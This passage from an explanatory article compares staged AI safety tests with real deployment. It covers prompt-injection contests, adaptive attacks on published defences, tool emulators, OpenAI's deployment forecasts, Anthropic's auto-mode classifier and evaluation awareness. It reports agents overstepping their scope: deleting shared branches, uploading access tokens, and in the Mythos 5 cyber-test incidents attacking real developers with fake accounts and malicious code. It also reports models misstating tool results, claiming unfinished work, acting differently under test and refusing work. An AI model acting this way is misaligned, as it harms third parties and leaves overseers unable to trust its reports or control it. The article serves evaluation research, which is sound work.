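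These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the same 8,648 successes are 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or some 320 per scenario. It resisted 99.5% of them, but they broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, participants with a 0.5% success rate would have broken it in about 80% of them, so Opus seems to have been much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

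Attackers in the contest saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers often would not have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so more time would still have helped the attackers.

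The organisers then turned the contest into a fixed benchmark by rerunning 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The models ranked in mostly the same order. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%), which had been the worst in the contest. Some of this agreement comes from how the benchmark was made, because it includes attacks that had already succeeded against each model, and more of these came from attacks on the weaker models.

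The rerun also shows how much a fixed benchmark's results depend on the model used to develop its attacks. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so testing Opus with only those attacks would have made it look immune. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models.

Automated attackers have improved since. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests recent models against each other as attackers and defenders. Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the largest budget tested. The success rate of an adaptive attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget.

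### Defences that looked nearly perfect

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is widest in tests of defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the defences were tested on AgentDojo with both kinds of attack: spotlighting, which marks off outside text from the user's instructions; prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text; and MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections. Against all three, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 or 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time.

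Neither set of figures can be used to rank these defences, because the results are nearly equal within each set, near the bottom of the scale in one and near the top in the other. Nasr and colleagues also used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against comparing the numbers. On a selection of scenarios, their best automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 human participants in a contest collectively broke every scenario.

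He et al. found a smaller gap. They tested seven defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Even so, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign.

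One defence, Progent, held up when *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested it. Progent works outside the model instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack, so rewording an injection should matter less. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%. This is encouraging, but the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and the paper concedes that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

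### Two errors in opposite directions

A fixed benchmark can make today's web look more dangerous than it is, because every test case contains an injection. Suppose an agent read pages at random from Common Crawl and followed injections as often as the models did for Khodayari and colleagues. It would follow about one in every

1 / (0.000008 × 0.016) ≈ 8 million pages,

and the usual result would be some nonsense in a summary. Even if the search had missed 99 of every 100 injections, the figure would be one page in 80,000. Real agents don't read pages at random, and one that handles job applications or product reviews would meet far more injections than this.

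The same benchmark can understate the risk from a determined attacker, who picks the agent, puts the text where the agent will read it, and rewrites it after each failure. The rarity of injections on the web and the success rate of a single fixed text are then irrelevant. For the seven models in the *BrowseSafe++* experiment, the chance of eventual success was 15 to about 160 times the success rate of the original injection.

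A small share of attacks from determined people is enough to change which model is safer. If a share q of the attacks on an agent come from people who adapt as persistently as the attacker in that experiment, and the rest are ordinary injections from the web, attacks succeed against Sonnet 5 in 2.05(1 − q) + 30.66q per cent of cases and against Kimi K2 in 0.59(1 − q) + 95.41q per cent. The two rates are equal at q = 0.022, so Kimi is safer only if fewer than about one attack in 45 is adaptive. Adaptive attackers probably want more than random numbers, so the threshold would be even lower in a comparison of expected harm.

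## Staged agent tasks and records of real use

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of mistakes by its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run changes on a live database. Each time, it was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Researchers have staged failures like these in several ways, and two AI companies have begun to compare staged results with records of real use.

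### A language model in place of the tools

Testers can't give an unproven agent a real mailbox or bank account, and building safe copies takes a long time. In ToolEmu (2024), Ruan and colleagues avoided the problem by using GPT-4 to simulate the tools. It reads each command the agent issues and writes the reply a real tool might have given. According to the catalogue by Li and colleagues, ToolEmu covers 311 tools with 144 test cases, and a test takes about 15 minutes instead of about eight hours in a real sandbox.

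When an emulator makes up a tool's replies, it can show dangers that the real tool would not pose. Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of ToolEmu's reported failures as real risks. *Breaking Agents* (2024), which used the same kind of emulator, suggests that some false alarms occur because real tools may have safety precautions that the emulator leaves out. For example, a real bank might refuse a transfer that the emulated bank carries out.

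The review measures precision, but it can't measure how many failures the emulator misses. An emulated folder contains only the files GPT-4 generated. A real folder might have a backup drive attached, which a clean-up command would also erase, but an agent that runs the command would look safe in the emulator.

An overall precision of 68.8% also does not show that ToolEmu ranks agents correctly, because precision may differ between agents. For example, if ToolEmu reports 40 failures for agent A and 56 for agent B, and reviewers confirm 34 of A's and 32 of B's, overall precision is 66/96, or 68.8%. ToolEmu would then rank A as safer, even though B has fewer confirmed failures.

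*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, an agent handles a building permit whose summary wrongly states that every inspection has passed. A simulated user presses it to finish quickly, and the agent closes the file despite having seen a record that the fire inspection is still pending. Twelve agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. The rate fell for most kinds of risk when the agent's instructions included a warning about its authority, so the measured rate depends partly on a few sentences that each company would write for itself. GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, built the tools, simulated the user and acted as the main judge. If it misrepresents what goes wrong in offices, that error could affect every part of the test, although Jia and colleagues did check the verdicts against other models and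 people.

### Working tools in a closed office

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a working command line, file system and browser inside a sealed container, with local copies of websites for sharing files and managing code. Language models played colleagues and customers. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to vary them, which produced 356. Some tasks involve no hostile person. In one of these, GPT-4o, as the agent, wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code, where anyone who can read the code can copy it.

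The researchers scored each run in two ways. A script checked whether specific damage had occurred by the end, such as a deleted file, and GPT-4.1 read the whole run and judged whether the agent had acted unsafely, even if it failed to finish. Both rates below exclude runs where the agent never reached the hazard.

| Model | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Damage according to the script | Never reached the hazard |
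|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% |

The script and GPT-4.1 rank the seven models in largely opposite orders, with 17 of the 21 pairs reversed (τ = −0.62). The script's results for five of the models are too close to separate, but it scores Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 clearly worse than the others, while GPT-4.1 rates both among the three safest. One likely reason is that more capable agents finish more of what they start, including harmful actions. GPT-4.1 also missed more of the damage these two models did, rating runs safe despite damage in about 14 to 15% of their tasks, compared with 6 to 9% for the other five models.

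How often an agent meets a hazard also depends on its ability. GPT-5 reached the hazard more often than DeepSeek-R1, but acted unsafely less often once it did. GPT-4.1's verdicts imply that GPT-5 acted unsafely in 34% of all tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in 32%.

A benchmark can use realistic tools and still score runs unreliably. Two experts labelled 72% of a sample of about 100 GPT-4o runs unsafe, while the GPT-4.1 judge labelled 36% unsafe. The judge mostly missed failures, whereas ToolEmu's known errors are false alarms. Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat their unsafe rates as lower bounds.

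The mix of users also matters. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resembles the imaginary agent that handled attacks well and ordinary hazards badly. It acted unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user, one of the lowest rates among the seven models. When the request was harmless and no colleague was hostile, it acted unsafely in 85.7% of tasks, the highest rate of the seven.

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds an attack to every one of a set of ordinary errands, such as ordering food or booking travel. For example, a false product description leads an agent to order food that the user is allergic to. Seven agents broke the relevant safety rule in 25 to 60% of 750 tasks. Two people checked each automatic verdict and corrected fewer than 5%, so the scoring is much more reliable than in OpenAgentSafety. But these rates are averages that give equal weight to five points of attack, one of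 which assumes that the attacker can rewrite the agent's governing instructions. Several agents failed more than 80% of the time when the attacker had that much control or could alter tool results. A tester could measure harm without an attacker by running the original errands and applying the same safety rules.

Logs from ordinary capability tests can reveal such unprovoked failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

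### Forecasts from real conversations

The most direct comparison of predicted and real behaviour comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, builds on a December 2025 post by three of the same researchers. The team takes real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts each kind of misbehaviour, and the resulting rate is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the rate in real conversations with the new model.

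The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives five of the results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies. None of these kinds of misbehaviour requires an attacker.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
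| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The last predicted the wrong direction of change and was too low by a factor of 21. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were more useful where behaviour changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was.

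Williams and colleagues froze these forecasts before looking at the real results, but after the model's release, because they had improved the method in the meantime. The same grader scored the forecasts and the real results. Any misbehaviour it can't detect is missing from both, so close agreement between them is not evidence that the grader detects all misbehaviour.

### Hard prompts and the order of models

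The study also tested OpenAI's usual safety evaluations, which consist of real prompts selected for difficulty because they had previously led models to misbehave. They cover nine kinds of disallowed content. In the 13 cases where a new model's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change seven times and the simulated conversations 12 times. Three of the hard prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of them, so the test couldn't detect a change.

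The results for hateful content show how a test can predict each change and still rank the models badly.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to hard prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe answers in real use, per 100,000 replies | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

The hard prompts correctly show the rate rising, falling and rising again. But they make GPT-5.4 look safer than GPT-5, when its real rate is more than three times as high. Three of the six pairs of models are in the right order and three are reversed, so τ = 0. Across all nine categories, 29 pairs are in the right order, 17 are reversed and eight are tied, for an average τ of 0.22. The real ranking is also noisy, because some of the real differences are tiny and misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's release than between one model and the next.

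GPT-5's error rate on hard prompts for hateful content is about 1,000 times its rate in real use, and GPT-5.2's is about 120 times, so no single correction factor would work for both. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard prompts don't represent average traffic. These prompts came from real users, so selecting hard cases can by itself make a test unrepresentative of real use, even when nothing in the test is artificial.

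### From chat to agents

The ChatGPT forecasts cover a single reply and exclude conversations with attached files. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and services that have since changed. Even in the ChatGPT forecasts, the largest errors came mainly from poor reproduction of the original environment. Williams and colleagues separated this effect from changes in what users asked and found that perfect reproduction would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

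For agents, they also used a language model to simulate the tools, as ToolEmu did, but gave it much more information. They drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

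GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in real sessions and in simulations of them. This is better evidence of realism than ToolEmu's review because it compares overall rates of misbehavior, not just the failures that a test reported. However, it compares a model with itself, so someone would still need to forecast a new agent's failures and check the forecast after release.

The method can't yet reliably detect rare disasters. If an agent erases an important database once in ten million sessions, a simulation of one million sessions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Staged tests can create the conditions for such a disaster, but they can't measure how often those conditions arise in real use.

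Companies rarely share private conversations with outsiders, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. 63.9% of the time, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

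### One safeguard on real and generated dangers

Anthropic has tested a safeguard on both kinds of danger. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a classifier built on another Claude model approves or blocks actions instead. A fast filter, tuned to block too much, checks each risky action, and a slower stage rechecks those the filter flags.

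| Test set | Cases | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked wrongly | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full classifier missed real dangers three times as often as generated ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for real dangers could be from about 9% to 30%, but even the low end is above the rate for generated cases. The generated test alone would have made the product look considerably safer than it was.

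The two sets differ in the type of danger as well as in whether the cases are real or generated, so the gap doesn't show that generated cases are inherently easier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. There is less doubt about consent when an agent secretly sends passwords to a stranger's website. A fairer test would compare real and generated cases of the same danger, either overeager actions or data theft.

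The 52 real cases are also a biased sample. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set omits any damage that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, so the miss rates may be lower than they would be on new cases.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compares two safeguards on both planted and real dangers, which the first test did not do. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

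| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands let through | 86.4% | 11.0% |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode did better than manual approval in both settings, by a factor of about eight on planted commands but less than three in real sessions. LAVA-M similarly ranked QSYM and AFL in the right order but exaggerated the better fuzzer's lead. Testers who weren't working on their own projects may have read the requests less carefully than they would at work. In the real sessions, people chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions and are not rates of harm for all users. Because only two safeguards were compared, the two rankings would agree by chance half the time.

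In a third test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted generated attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

An agent may behave differently in a test than in real use if it concludes from its surroundings that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The fuzzing experiments don't have this problem, because a program with a planted bug crashes on the triggering input whether a tester or an attacker sends it.

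Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A third, broader measure counted any reasoning about how people might grade or oversee it.

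| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Staged tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Staged tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

(Scheming means secretly working against the developers' aims, and reward hacking means gaming a score instead of doing the task.)

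The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Spotting a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted, as the second column shows. The 26.8% pools 15 staged tests with uneven results. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an evaluation in eight of them, but did so 43.7% of the time in a much larger one about sabotaging safety evaluations. If all 15 counted equally, the average would be about 4.5%.

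Training can increase evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an OpenAI model whose rate rose from 2% early in a training run to 20.6% late in the same run. The highest recent figure is from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

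That figure shows that the test rarely passed for ordinary work. It doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result, or how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. Both matter. Suppose an agent misbehaves at a rate u when it takes a situation to be real and v when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share s of test cases and a share t of real ones, then

real rate − test rate = (s − t)(u − v).

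If an agent suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 5% of real ones, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it isn't suspicious and 2% when it is (the last three figures are invented), it misbehaves in 2.3% of test cases and 9.6% of real ones. Another agent that misbehaves 5% of the time in both settings would look worse in the test but be safer in use. The first agent's gap between test and real use disappears if it is equally suspicious in both, or if suspicion has no effect on its behaviour.

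Researchers know much less about *u* and *v* than about *s*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a particular choice it made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

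Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a good result hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models as coding assistants in a staged AI laboratory and confirmed no case of sabotage, although the models often refused to do the work. The absence of confirmed sabotage could mean that the models wouldn't sabotage real work or that they recognised the staging.

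### Real break-ins during tests

Believing that it is being tested can also make an agent more reckless, so that v is greater than u. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

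These break-ins show that a test can cause real harm, and that a model may continue to treat real systems as simulated despite evidence to the contrary. They don't show how often the same models would attack real systems during ordinary work, when the usual safeguards are on and nobody has told them the targets are simulated. The number of transcripts doesn't give us that rate either. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, but its first scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them.

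AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, with internet access switched on deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports ten such runs out of 122 across all seven models. The other six models therefore had one in 79 runs, or about 1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.

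Researchers at AISI then recreated the incident with simulated people, much as Magma puts old bugs back into current code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often repeated the attack and often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. This is a rare case in which a staged test reproduced a harmful action that had already occurred outside a test, though the researchers knew what to look for.

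The replications also weaken the argument that bad results can be dismissed because the model thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

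Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. If training is the reason, the newer models should also overstep less often than Mythos 5 in real work. But if they recognised the evaluation instead, they could do better in every staged replication and still be no safer when they take the people involved to be real.
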